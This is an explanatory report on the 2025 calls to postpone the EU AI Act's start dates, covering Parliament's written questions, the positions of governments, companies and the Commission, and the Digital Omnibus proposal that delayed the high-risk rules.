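# European Parliament questions in 2025 on delaying the EU AI Act

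## The AI Act's timetable and how written questions work

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for others that it classes as high-risk, and puts separate duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, but almost none of its duties applied that day. They start in stages, each on an application date, the day from which people and companies must comply.

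During 2025, companies, trade associations and some national governments asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to delay some of the AI Act's start dates. People in Brussels called this "stopping the clock", meaning that the duties would begin later but otherwise stay the same. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wrote to the Commission to ask whether it intended to agree. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and an amended version of the proposal became law in summer 2026.

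### The original dates

Article 113 of the Act sets a general application date of 2 August 2026, with exceptions. Mishcon's *Article 113*, a law firm's copy of the original wording, lists them. The chapters on general provisions and banned practices applied from 2 February 2025. Several others, including the one on general-purpose models, applied from 2 August 2025. Article 6(1), which covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, was to apply from 2 August 2027. The exceptions do not include the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, so the general date applied to them.

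The table gives an example for each date. The examples of banned and high-risk systems come from the European Commission's *AI Act*, its public overview of the law. The example of a general-purpose model comes from EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the Parliament's research service.

| Original date | What starts to apply | Example | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; a duty to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it ("AI literacy") | Software that reads employees' emotions at work (banned) | 2 August 2025, for the bans |
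| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models | OpenAI's GPT models | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Annex III high-risk rules; transparency rules | Software that sorts job applicants' CVs | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | A safety component in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2027 |

In the top two rows, the duty and the fine start on different days. The chapter on penalties began on 2 August 2025, so for six months the bans were binding but no authority could impose the Act's fines for breaking them. For general-purpose models the gap was a full year. Article 113 excludes one provision, Article 101, from the group that began in August 2025. Article 101 lets the Commission fine model providers up to 3% of their global annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. It has no date of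 its own, so it took the Act's default date of 2 August 2026. The Commission's powers to demand documents from a provider and to evaluate a model began on that date too. A provider whose model was already on the market before August 2025 had until August 2027 to make it comply.

So a call in mid-2025 to "delay the rules for models" could mean delaying the duties, which were weeks away, or the fines, which were more than a year away.

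Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system that is on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly (systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030). Postponing the start date by a year would therefore give companies more time to comply and also extend the exemption to another year's worth of products.

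### Standards and the code of practice

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. Article 15, for instance, calls for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figures. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide the detail an engineer needs to build, say, a CV-sorting tool. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request. EPRS notes that the bodies responsible for AI, CEN and CENELEC, received their request in May 2023.

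A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity". Once the standard's reference is in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must assume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless they prove otherwise.

No company has to use a standard. Private organisations write the standards, industry's own experts do much of the drafting, and neither the Parliament nor the national governments vote on the text, so it would be odd if a standard could bind anyone by itself. The Act's requirements are binding, but a company may meet them in its own way if it can show that it has done so. This is slower and leaves more doubt than using a standard. The disadvantage is more tangible for makers of biometric systems such as face recognition, who may assess their own products if they have applied the relevant standards but must bring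 in an outside assessor if there is no standard to apply.

The original Act did not make its application dates depend on the standards being ready. When the standards ran late, the dates stayed the same, and this mismatch became one of the main arguments for a delay. As a fallback, Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" where standards are missing, and following them brings the same presumption of conformity.

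General-purpose models have a code of practice instead. Outside experts drafted it in a process run by the Commission, and it too appeared later than planned. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can use the code to show how they meet their duties under the Act. Those that decline have the same duties but must show compliance another way. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but EPRS points out that only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards on general-purpose models, so the code was still the closest equivalent.

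### Who can move a date

The AI Act's application dates are set in the regulation itself, so changing them requires new legislation. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission proposes an amendment, and the Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, must both adopt the same text. The eventual amendment followed this procedure. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. Until such an amendment is in force, the old dates remain law, even if the Commission has proposed changing them or said it would like to.

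The Commission can change some parts of some EU laws by itself, through delegated acts. As Pichon and Rasmussen (2025) explain in *The European Parliament's oversight powers*, it can do so only if the Parliament and the Council have granted it that power in the law concerned, and the Parliament can object to the result. The AI Act grants several such powers, including one to add new uses to the high-risk list in Annex III. None of them lets the Commission change the application dates in Article 113, so delaying the rules for the uses on that list would require a new law.

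The full procedure could move quickly, as a recent delay to other laws had shown. On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone parts of two laws on corporate sustainability. One requires companies to report on their environmental and social impact; the other requires the largest companies to check their supply chains for human rights and environmental harm, a duty known as due diligence. The Parliament used its urgent procedure and approved the delay on 3 April, by 531 votes to 69. The Council approved it on 14 April, 47 days after the proposal. Directive (EU) 2025/794, soon nicknamed the "stop-the-clock" directive, gave companies that had not yet started reporting two more years and the first companies under the due diligence law one more year.

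The Commission had split its plans into two texts, one that changed only dates and another that rewrote the duties themselves. The first passed quickly because it contained so little, while negotiators did not reach a deal on the second until December 2025. The precedent was encouraging to anyone who wanted to delay the AI Act, but even at the same speed, the Commission would have had to propose a delay by mid-June 2025 to stop the general-purpose model rules from starting on 2 August.

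### Asking the Commission a written question

MEPs could ask the Commission whether such a proposal was coming, and Article 230 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union obliges it to reply to questions from the Parliament or its Members. Pichon and Rasmussen count parliamentary questions among the Parliament's ten main tools for scrutinising the Commission. Under Rule 144 of the Parliament's Rules of Procedure, any Member, political group or committee may submit a written question (European Parliament, 2026).

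An ordinary question has a reference number starting with E, and the answer is due within six weeks of the Commission receiving notice of the question. Each Member may also label one question a month as a priority question, which has a number starting with P and a three-week deadline. The register for early March 2026 includes priority questions on the fighting around Iran and Cyprus, and an ordinary question about honey and other products falsely sold as Greek. Several Members can sign the same question, as ten Members from five political groups did with a priority question about Nicaragua's visa rules.

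The Parliament limits how many questions its Members may ask. In April 2014, it voted by 598 to 66 for changes that included a cap of five questions a month per Member (Parltrack, *EP Rules of Procedure, Rule 116 and Annex II*). The present cap is twenty over any rolling period of three months. An annex to the Rules of Procedure also limits each question to 200 words and three sub-questions, and requires it to concern something within the powers of the institution that receives it (European Parliament, 2025).

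Two lesser-known limits on written questions apply to those about the AI Act. If the same or a similar question has been asked and answered in the past six months, the Parliament's staff send the new questioner a copy of the old answer. The new question goes to the Commission only if the Parliament's President decides that significant new developments justify it. A Member who asked about a delay a few months after a colleague could therefore receive an outdated answer. Members also may not question the Council about a law that is still going through the ordinary legislative procedure. This second limit does not apply to the Commission, so after 19 November 2025 Members could still ask the Commission about the postponement, but could not send written questions about it to the Council, where governments were negotiating it.

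### What an answer is worth

The reply is published under the name of one member of the Commission, usually the one responsible for the subject. Barroso (2013), in *Parliamentary question*, for example, replied "on behalf of the Commission" about a trade agreement, and the published answer has the question's number with the letters ASW added. Although one Commissioner signs the reply, Tibor Navracsics, then a Commissioner, told MEPs in a 2017 debate that the whole College, meaning all the Commissioners together, gives the answer after wide internal consultation. He also said that the Commission sets itself an indicative limit on length, according to the European Parliament's record of the debate, *Kommissionens svar på skriftlige forespørgsler* ("The Commission's answers to written questions", 2017). The Commission had sent more than 9,500 replies in 2016, about 40 a day.

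A text that passes through that many offices tends to be cautious. Daniel Caspary, the German MEP who opened the debate on behalf of 246 Members, complained that when the Commission replied that it was still examining a matter, it usually never came back to it. Ivan Jakovčić, a Croatian MEP who had by then asked 519 questions, said the answers were mostly generalities. Navracsics explained the vagueness by saying that the Commission contains people from several political families and cannot take a partisan line, and that Members often ask about things outside its powers. The second reason has some force for questions about delaying the AI Act, since the Commission could not have promised a delay. It has much less force for questions that asked only whether the Commission planned to propose one, because the Commission alone could decide that.

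Complaints continued in 2025. In May, more than seventy MEPs, led by Piotr Müller of Poland, protested that replies arrived late and that their content was "increasingly poor", according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary questions to European Commission are not "a bureaucratic formality"* (2025). Members can do little about this. The six-week and three-week deadlines come from the Parliament's own rules, and Navracsics had pointed out in the 2017 debate that the Treaty sets none. Whether a single MEP can go to court over a bad answer was still legally unsettled in early 2026, when the German MEP Fabio De Masi sued the Commission over its reply to a question about arms industry lobbying. De Masi wants the judges to decide whether the Commission has to answer properly, and whether an individual Member can enforce that right or only the Parliament as a whole, according to Follow the Money's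 *MEP takes Commission to court over 'useless' parliamentary answers* (2026). His claim rests on Article 230, Brussels Signal (2026) reported.

Even a full and punctual answer does not bind the Commission to a course of action. It is not a legal act, and the Commission can still propose a law whenever it chooses. If a Commissioner writes in September that the rules will apply on the dates in the Act, that correctly describes the law at the time, but the Commission can still propose changing those dates in November. An answer that the Commission has "no plans" for something describes its intentions on the day it replied, and readers can test it only against what the Commission was doing at the time and what it did next.

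EU law sometimes holds the Commission to a timetable it has announced. In *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026), decided in November 2026, the General Court found that the Commission had broken the law by failing to set a new timeline for its promised ban on caged farming after the first one expired. That obligation comes from the regulation on citizens' initiatives, which are petitions that let a million or more Europeans call on the Commission to propose a law. No comparable regulation covers written questions, so the Commission has no duty to write to a Member again if it changes its mind after answering.

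## Who asked for a delay in 2025, and why

Between June and October 2025, several governments, many companies and a former Italian prime minister asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted to postpone every duty that had not yet started, while others wanted to postpone only the high-risk rules. Most did not say how long the delay should last.

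| Date (2025) | Who | Duties to postpone | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 June | Poland, chairing the Council | Those for which standards or similar tools are missing | None given |
| 6 June | Czechia | Parts of the Act not yet in force | Two years |
| 6 June | Germany | Those affected by late standards | "Open" to an extension, none given |
| 26 June | CCIA Europe, a technology trade association | The Act generally, with stress on general-purpose models | Until the missing elements are in place |
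| 3 July | Leaders of 46 companies and four industry groups | General-purpose models and high-risk systems | Two years |
| 16 September | Mario Draghi | High-risk systems | Until the drawbacks are clearer |
| 10 October | Denmark's digital minister | High-risk systems | None given |

### The ministers' meeting of 6 June

Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, presented the idea of a delay to ministers. Its paper of 2 June, the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), lists many ways to simplify digital law. One is to reuse the mechanism from the sustainability laws to postpone application dates "if compliance tools like standards are not available". Poland described the entries as ideas that stakeholders had raised repeatedly, and offered them "for further analysis". It had invited BusinessEurope, DigitalEurope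 and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, among others, to a round table in April, so in this first call from a government, Poland was partly passing on industry's own request. But its deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, also argued for the mechanism in the public session, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*.

Reports date the meeting to either 5 or 6 June. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2025) show that transport ministers met on Thursday 5 June and telecoms ministers on Friday 6 June. The Polish paper came up on the Friday under "any other business", and the Council only "took note" of it.

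Jan Kavalírek, Czechia's deputy industry minister, asked for two more years. Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* reported that he meant all parts of the Act not yet in place, while heise online's *AI Regulation* mentions only some of them. Table.Media reported that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was "very open to reviewing the extension of implementation deadlines" because the standards were late. Spain's minister, Óscar López, objected, telling colleagues, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks." He supported simpler rules but did not want simplification to become deregulation.

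Sweden joined the calls for a delay later in the month. Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the Swedish parliament that it was confusing for the Act to take effect without common standards, according to Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*. In July he wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to ask for a grace period, MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025) later reported.

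### The companies' letters

On 26 June, CCIA Europe called on EU leaders meeting in Brussels to have the Commission postpone the Act "until all missing elements are in place". Agence Europe noted that the association represents large, mainly American digital companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Sifted's *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act* reports that European start-ups and investors, including Synthesia and Lovable, published a similar appeal at about the same time.

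The best-known call came on 3 July, when the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies, published an open letter to von der Leyen and three other commissioners. The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the general-purpose model duties, then a month away, and the high-risk duties due from August 2026. Out-Law News' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) quotes their two reasons, that companies needed time for "reasonable implementation" and that the Commission needed time for "further simplification of the new rules". The second reason went beyond a complaint about missing paperwork, because the signatories hoped that the rules themselves would change during the pause.

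News reports disagree about how many people signed. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025), citing the Financial Times, counted the chief executives of 44 companies. Techzine's *46 European CEOs want two-year pause for EU AI Act* has 46, Quinn, in *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*, has 49 and Out-Law News has 50. The full list in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* has 50 entries, but three are trade associations and one is the Initiative itself, which explains the gap between 46 and 50. The figures of 44 and 49 remain unexplained; perhaps some signatories joined late, or reporters counted differently. Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, included Siemens among the signatories, but the list has Siemens Energy, a separate firm.

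### General-purpose models: the late code

The letter combined two complaints based on different facts. For general-purpose models, the missing document was the code of practice, which was due in early May 2025 but had not appeared by the start of July. The duties it explains began on 2 August, so providers had to prepare for the rules and decide whether to sign the code without having seen the final text.

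That was a fair complaint, but a two-year delay was a poor remedy for it. Nobody had to sign the code, and the Commission could not fine a model provider until August 2026. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson on digital matters, told Kroet that enforcement would start in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. It was also too late to change the law before the duties began.

Standerski had seen this difficulty in June. He told Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*, that any delay should depend on whether the compliance tools, including the code, were ready. But he acknowledged that the model rules would start in August, while the Commission planned to propose its amendments only in the last quarter of the year. As a stopgap, he suggested that the Commission informally promise not to take governments to court for failing to implement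 the law in the meantime. This would have done little for the companies, since the Commission itself enforces the rules on models.

The argument became much weaker after the final code came out on 10 July. Draghi, a former European Central Bank president and Italian prime minister, no longer saw a problem with this part of the Act when he spoke at a European Commission conference on 16 September. According to the Commission's transcript, he said that the first rules had "landed without major complications" and that the codes, which most major developers had signed, had "clarified responsibilities". He wanted to pause only the next stage, the high-risk rules, "until we better understand the drawbacks".

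### High-risk systems: the late standards

The complaint about high-risk systems grew stronger over the same months. In April 2025, CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies writing the standards, said that work due by August would extend into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). Slides that their AI committee showed to national officials in September give an earlier original deadline, April 2025 (Council of the EU, 2025, *Standards in support of AI Act*). The Commission had since issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the month when most high-risk rules were to start. The committee did not expect to meet that deadline either, and projected its first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

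In October, CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip its final vote if the public consultation went well. Once a standard is published, the Commission still has to review it before listing it in the Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies could therefore expect to have no standard that gave them a presumption of conformity on 2 August 2026.

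Denmark, which took over the Council presidency in July, supported a pause. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, told Stieffatre on 10 October, in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, that for companies that had no standards to follow, "if they can't comply, what's the point?" Stieffatre lists Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as other supporters.

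ANEC (2025), which represents consumers in the bodies that write standards, disputes that companies can't comply without standards. It told the Commission that standards are voluntary tools and "not a precondition for legal obligations". It argued that the Act already lists the risk categories and duties, and that companies are used to working under laws whose standards arrive later. The Commission had taken the same view of the law in April, when Regnier told Kroet (*EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*) that standards "are not mandatory" and that providers could develop high-risk systems without them. He added, however, that standards would make compliance "much easier".

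ANEC is right about the law, and Stage Olsen overstates the problem. But ANEC calls working without standards an "inconvenience", which seems too mild for a small company that must defend its own reading of the Act to a regulator. Whether the extra burden justifies a delay depends on how large it is and on what the people the rules protect would lose by waiting.

Campaigners opposed any delay in a joint letter to three commissioners on 9 July. Forty-three organisations, including ANEC, and nine individuals signed 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They wrote that the EU should not use simplification to deregulate "in the absence of credible evidence that this would be necessary or effective". They were referring to simplification in general, but wanted the same test for any change to the AI Act, including a full impact assessment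 and a public consultation.

This answers the companies better on whether a delay would be effective than on whether it was necessary. The standards bodies' own timetable was good evidence that the standards would be late, but there was much less evidence that postponing the rules would solve the problem. Even Standerski had doubts. He told Bertuzzi that some people feared a conditional start date would never arrive, while others thought that after a six-month delay "we will be in the same situation". A postponement could also tempt companies to slow their work on the standards, since industry experts do much of the drafting. Poland later suggested a narrower measure, suspending fines for high-risk systems for six to twelve months while national authorities kept their supervisory powers, according to CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems*.

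The campaigners also claimed that industry was mainly responsible for the delay it was complaining about. They cited research on how heavily companies influence the standards, but offered no separate evidence that companies had delayed them. ANEC, which sits in on the work, blamed technical complexity, poor management, and both ignorance and "obfuscation" about how to draft standards. The committee's slides also mention complexity, along with the time it takes to reach consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard.

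### What the Commission said in public

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied to ministers at the meeting on 6 June that if the standards and guidelines came too late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts" of the law. She added that the discussion itself was creating uncertainty and making companies less willing to engage with the rules. A Commission spokesperson then told Andrews that "all options remain open". Bertuzzi understood that the Commission's internal discussions had so far covered only the high-risk rules.

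In an interview with Politico at the start of July, Virkkunen said the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules. On 4 July, Regnier told reporters there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) presented this as a dismissal of calls for delay, and IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* said he had "ended speculation".

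In the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), Regnier listed the duties he had in mind, including those for high-risk systems due in August 2026. This rules out reconciling the two statements by supposing that Virkkunen meant high-risk systems and Regnier meant only general-purpose models, whose rules were four weeks away.

The statements are also compatible because Regnier was describing the law as it stood, while Virkkunen was talking about whether to propose a new one. Regnier explained that there was no pause because the Act contained "legal deadlines". When a reporter asked whether the decision Virkkunen had promised for August would still come, he said he would "of course confirm" what she had said, and then that "we'll take it from there". He had also noted that a simplification package was coming later in the year. He was openly flexible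 on the code of practice, saying that signatories could discuss with the Commission when their commitments would start.

So Regnier had not ruled out a delay to the high-risk rules, although reporters understandably thought he had. His statement that there was "very little we can do about" the deadlines was also misleading, since the Commission could propose new dates and was considering doing so. Kai Zenner, chief of staff to the German MEP Axel Voss, explained the mixed messages to Andrews in June by saying that the Commission was "heavily divided", with different camps fighting each other.

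On 6 August, Bertuzzi (2025), in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*, reported that the decision expected that month would not come until September at the earliest. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back*, found that by 3 September the Commission had postponed it again, partly because governments were slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the Act. A meeting of the AI Board, where national representatives coordinate on the Act, moved from 18 September to 24 October.

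According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, Virkkunen said later in September that she opposed a delay, while the Commission was considering whether to propose one in November or December. Her opposition depended on the standards being ready. On 11 November, eight days before the Commission proposed a delay, she told Euronews (2025) that they needed to be ready "one year before the next phase". That phase was due in August 2026, so the standards were already three months late.

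## What MEPs asked and what the Commission answered

Web searches in English, German, French and Italian found no written question to the Commission from 2025 about postponing the AI Act, though the Parliament's register may contain one. This report therefore has no written answers from before and after 19 November to compare.

MEPs wrote to the Commission about other aspects of the Act, and some raised the delay in person. The searches found one question with its full answer, about the Act's burden on small companies. It was asked in October 2024, before the campaign for a delay.

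### Is the Act too heavy?

Within weeks of the AI Act entering into force, the Commission faced the complaint that the law was too demanding for European companies. On 17 September 2024, Mathilde Androuët, of the right-wing group Patriots for Europe, pointed out in *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Androuët, 2024) that only 2% of AI patents awarded between 2010 and 2022 came from the EU and the UK. She cited Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's original proposal and had reportedly said that "the regulatory bar may have been placed too high" and feared that legal uncertainty would paralyse European firms.

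Companies made much the same argument about uncertainty when they asked for a delay the following summer. Androuët, however, asked only whether the Commission shared Mazzini's fears and regrets (E-001729/2024). She did not request a delay or any other action, and the Commission could answer either way without committing itself to anything.

Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Conservatives and Reformists group, was more practical. On 21 October 2024, Müller (2024), in *AI Act implementation relief*, asked three questions about start-ups and other small companies (E-002203/2024), referring to Draghi's report on European competitiveness from the month before. Virkkunen (2025) replied for the Commission on 21 January, and most of her points correspond to one of his questions.

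| What Müller asked | What Virkkunen replied | What she left open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Commission considering lighter rules for tech start-ups, and what is it doing to reduce the barriers they face? | The Commission wants simpler legislation. The Act's main duties apply to only a few systems, and for many of those a self-assessment is enough. | Whether it was considering lighter rules |
| How will the EU help small companies comply, especially with the high-risk rules? | National governments must offer training and "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can develop AI in a controlled setting. EU-backed advice hubs and testing facilities also help. | How far this help would cover the high-risk rules |
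| Is it planning financial support for the extra costs? | Nothing specific, beyond the hubs and testing facilities | Whether companies would get any money |

In most of the reply, Virkkunen either defended the Act or listed help that already existed or that the law already required. She mentioned simplification only in the opening sentence, where she described the Commission as "highly committed on reducing administrative burdens and simplifying legislation". That left open whether the Commission would change the AI Act.

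The support was also less substantial than it sounds. Virkkunen said that more than 150 hubs had delivered over 20,000 services to small and medium-sized companies, but she did not say how many of those services concerned the AI Act. Article 57 of the original Act gave governments until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox running, so a start-up in a country that used all that time would have got access to one on the day most of the high-risk rules began to apply.

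Virkkunen did not mention application dates or harmonised standards, and Müller had not asked about either. Still, Virkkunen's point about self-assessment is weaker without the standards, because a company assessing its own system needs to know what counts as good enough. In January 2025 the standards were due in three months. The European Commission later cited their lateness as the reason the high-risk rules needed more time, according to its *Scope and objectives*, part of its public guidance on the Act.

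The reply took three months, although the deadline was six weeks. The delay may be partly because a new Commission, including Virkkunen, took office on 1 December. Four months later, Müller led the MEPs' protest about late and poor answers.

### Definitions and the code of practice

Other Members asked what the Act meant. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, sent the Commission several questions about it in late 2024. Parltrack's *3 Written questions of Svenja HAHN* lists one on the use of remote biometric identification in public spaces, one on the definition of an "AI system" and one on how the Commission appointed the chairs overseeing the drafting of the code of practice. None of the titles mentions the Act's dates.

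Hahn and Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, asked the question about the definition on 18 November 2024. They wanted to know how the Act distinguishes AI from simple statistical methods, and whether its definition matches international standards. A company must first determine whether its software meets the definition, because the Act's rules on AI systems don't apply to software that falls outside it. On 9 March 2025, five weeks after the bans began to apply, Table.Media's *What is an AI system?* (2025) reported that the answer had come after "long months of waiting" and left many questions open.

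The only set of written questions about the Act that surfaced from mid-2025 came from MEPs who feared that the Commission was being too lenient with companies. On 9 July, six days after the European chief executives asked for a two-year pause, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that a cross-party group had sent the Commission questions about the code for general-purpose models. The MEPs objected to "the last-minute removal of key areas of the code of practice", including public transparency, and to weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risks.

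These questions were unlikely to change the code, which came out the next day, well before any answer was due. At most, the Members could put their objections on record and make the Commission explain itself afterwards.

### Asking about the delay in person

In June 2025, members could ask Virkkunen about a delay more quickly in person than in writing, because she was due to meet the Parliament's group that monitors how the Act is put into practice. In late May, a Commission spokesperson had said that the rules for general-purpose models would start on 2 August as planned, but that "all options" were open for the coming simplification package, according to Table.Media's *Commission on the AI Act* (2025). On 6 June, Virkkunen told ministers that she did not rule out postponing parts of the law.

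Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who co-chaired the monitoring group, expected the possible pause to dominate the meeting in Strasbourg. Dataconomy's *Why the EU's landmark AI Act might not go as planned* (2025) reported that he wanted Virkkunen to tell the group what she intended to postpone and for how long. He also warned that a pause could undermine the beneficial parts of the law.

These were the right questions because the calls for a delay differed so much, and Virkkunen would have needed more than the dates in the Act to answer them. No published account of her reply has been found. According to IAPP, by early July McNamara was one of several MEPs who doubted that a delay would help.

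The clearest recorded reply to MEPs came on 22 September, when Yvo Volman, the Commission's director for data, told the Parliament's civil liberties committee, "There is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act." He added that a moratorium was "not on the table" and that the Commission was concentrating on making the rules work in practice. The coming digital omnibus would not completely overhaul the Act either. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, took this to mean that the Commission was not considering a "stop the clock" at all.

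Volman ruled out only an "overall" moratorium. His statement did not exclude pausing the high-risk rules alone, as Draghi had requested a week earlier. The Commission was considering such a pause, and Bertuzzi had reported that it expected interim political guidance from EU countries on 23 September, the day after the hearing.

Eight weeks after Volman spoke, the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules. He had not told the committee anything false, since a delay to one part of the Act is not an overall moratorium. But an MEP who left the hearing believing that the dates were safe would have been badly misled. Volman could have told the committee much more, just as accurately and without committing the Commission to anything, by saying that it was still deciding whether to delay those rules.

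After the Commission published its proposal, MEPs' questions shifted from which rules it wanted to delay to why. McNamara, by then one of the lead negotiators on the amendments, told a civil liberties committee hearing in early 2026 that many of the changes mirrored requests from large American technology companies. According to IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*, he asked how much those requests had influenced some governments' calls for a delay. Those governments usually said they were struggling to find the resources to enforce the Act.

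CCIA Europe's appeal and the American Chamber of Commerce's invitation to Poland's round table gave some basis for his suspicion. But the similarity between the companies' demands and the governments' does not prove that the companies persuaded the governments. European companies also wanted a delay, and the standards were late regardless of the lobbying.

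## How the Digital Omnibus moved the dates

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the high-risk rules until a set time after the Commission decided that companies had enough support to comply. If the Commission did not decide in time, the rules would start on a fixed date anyway.

### How the trigger would have worked

The Commission would first have to confirm, in a formal decision, that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These could include harmonised standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. The rules would apply six months after the decision to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and twelve months after it to AI in regulated products (Annex I). The latest possible start was 2 December 2027 for Annex III, sixteen months after the original date, and 2 August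 2028 for Annex I, twelve months after the original date.

Under the original Act, a company selling software for sorting job applicants' CVs had to comply from 2 August 2026. If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 March 2027, the company would have had to comply six months later, from 1 September 2027. With no decision, the date would have been 2 December 2027. A decision on 1 September 2027 would have made no difference, because the six months would have run until March 2028, past that final date.

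The decision could therefore only bring the rules forward from the final date, and probably not by much. With the standards expected in late 2026, a decision in early 2027 would have started the Annex III rules only a few months before December. The Commission could have acted sooner by relying on guidelines, but guidelines do not give companies the presumption of conformity that a standard does.

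The delay also affected the right to an explanation under Article 86, although the proposal did not change that article's date. People have this right when certain high-risk systems play a part in a decision that seriously affects them, which could include a rejected job application. Officials acknowledged in a presentation to governments, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), that no system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. Article 86 therefore has no practical effect until then.

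### What the proposal left alone

The proposal did not change the duties on providers of general-purpose models, which were already in force, although the business leaders who wrote in July had wanted relief from them too. It also kept 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine those providers.

The Commission proposed a short extension for marking AI-generated content. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. New systems would still have to do this from 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then would have until 2 February 2027. The Commission told governments that adding the marking to an existing system was harder, and that providers would need time after the code of practice was finished.

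The proposal also changed some duties, in addition to delaying dates. The Commission wanted to replace companies' AI literacy duty with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy training. It also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems used in high-risk areas if they had concluded that the systems themselves were not high-risk.

The Commission put the new dates and the other changes in the same text, which it had not done with the corporate sustainability laws. Companies would not get the delay until the Parliament and the Council had agreed on everything else, unless the two split the text.

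### The Commission's reasons

In the explanatory memorandum, which gives the reasons for the proposal, the Commission describes two main problems. Standards, guidance and other tools for the high-risk rules were missing, and governments were late in naming the authorities to supervise the rules and the bodies to assess products. The Commission expected these delays to raise compliance costs and slow innovation.

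Companies and governments had made the same complaint about standards all summer. The trigger closely resembles Poland's idea from June, and the two final dates addressed the fear that a conditional start date would never arrive. The late national authorities featured less in public calls for delay, though they had reportedly contributed to the Commission's indecision in September. The Commission did not repeat Draghi's argument about the rules' unknown drawbacks, and it presented its amendments as technical.

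As evidence, the memorandum cites 718 responses to three consultations in the spring, 513 responses to a call for evidence in the autumn, and answers from 106 small and medium-sized companies. It also mentions meetings with companies and other interested groups, and discussions with governments in June and September. Critics thought business had too large a part in this process. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, said that one Commission consultation on AI policy had 11 or 12 participants, all but one from industry.

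The memorandum does not mention questions from MEPs. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposal, cites the Parliament, but for a resolution of 11 September 2025 in favour of simpler single-market rules. Some MEPs had asked about a delay before the Commission proposed one, but this does not show that they influenced the proposal. The companies' letters, the ministers' requests and the missed deadlines for standards also came before the proposal.

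There is better evidence that governments and companies influenced what followed, at least its speed. Denmark, still chairing the Council, wrote on 10 December that it would move quickly "based on wishes from the Commission, Member States and European companies", according to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025).

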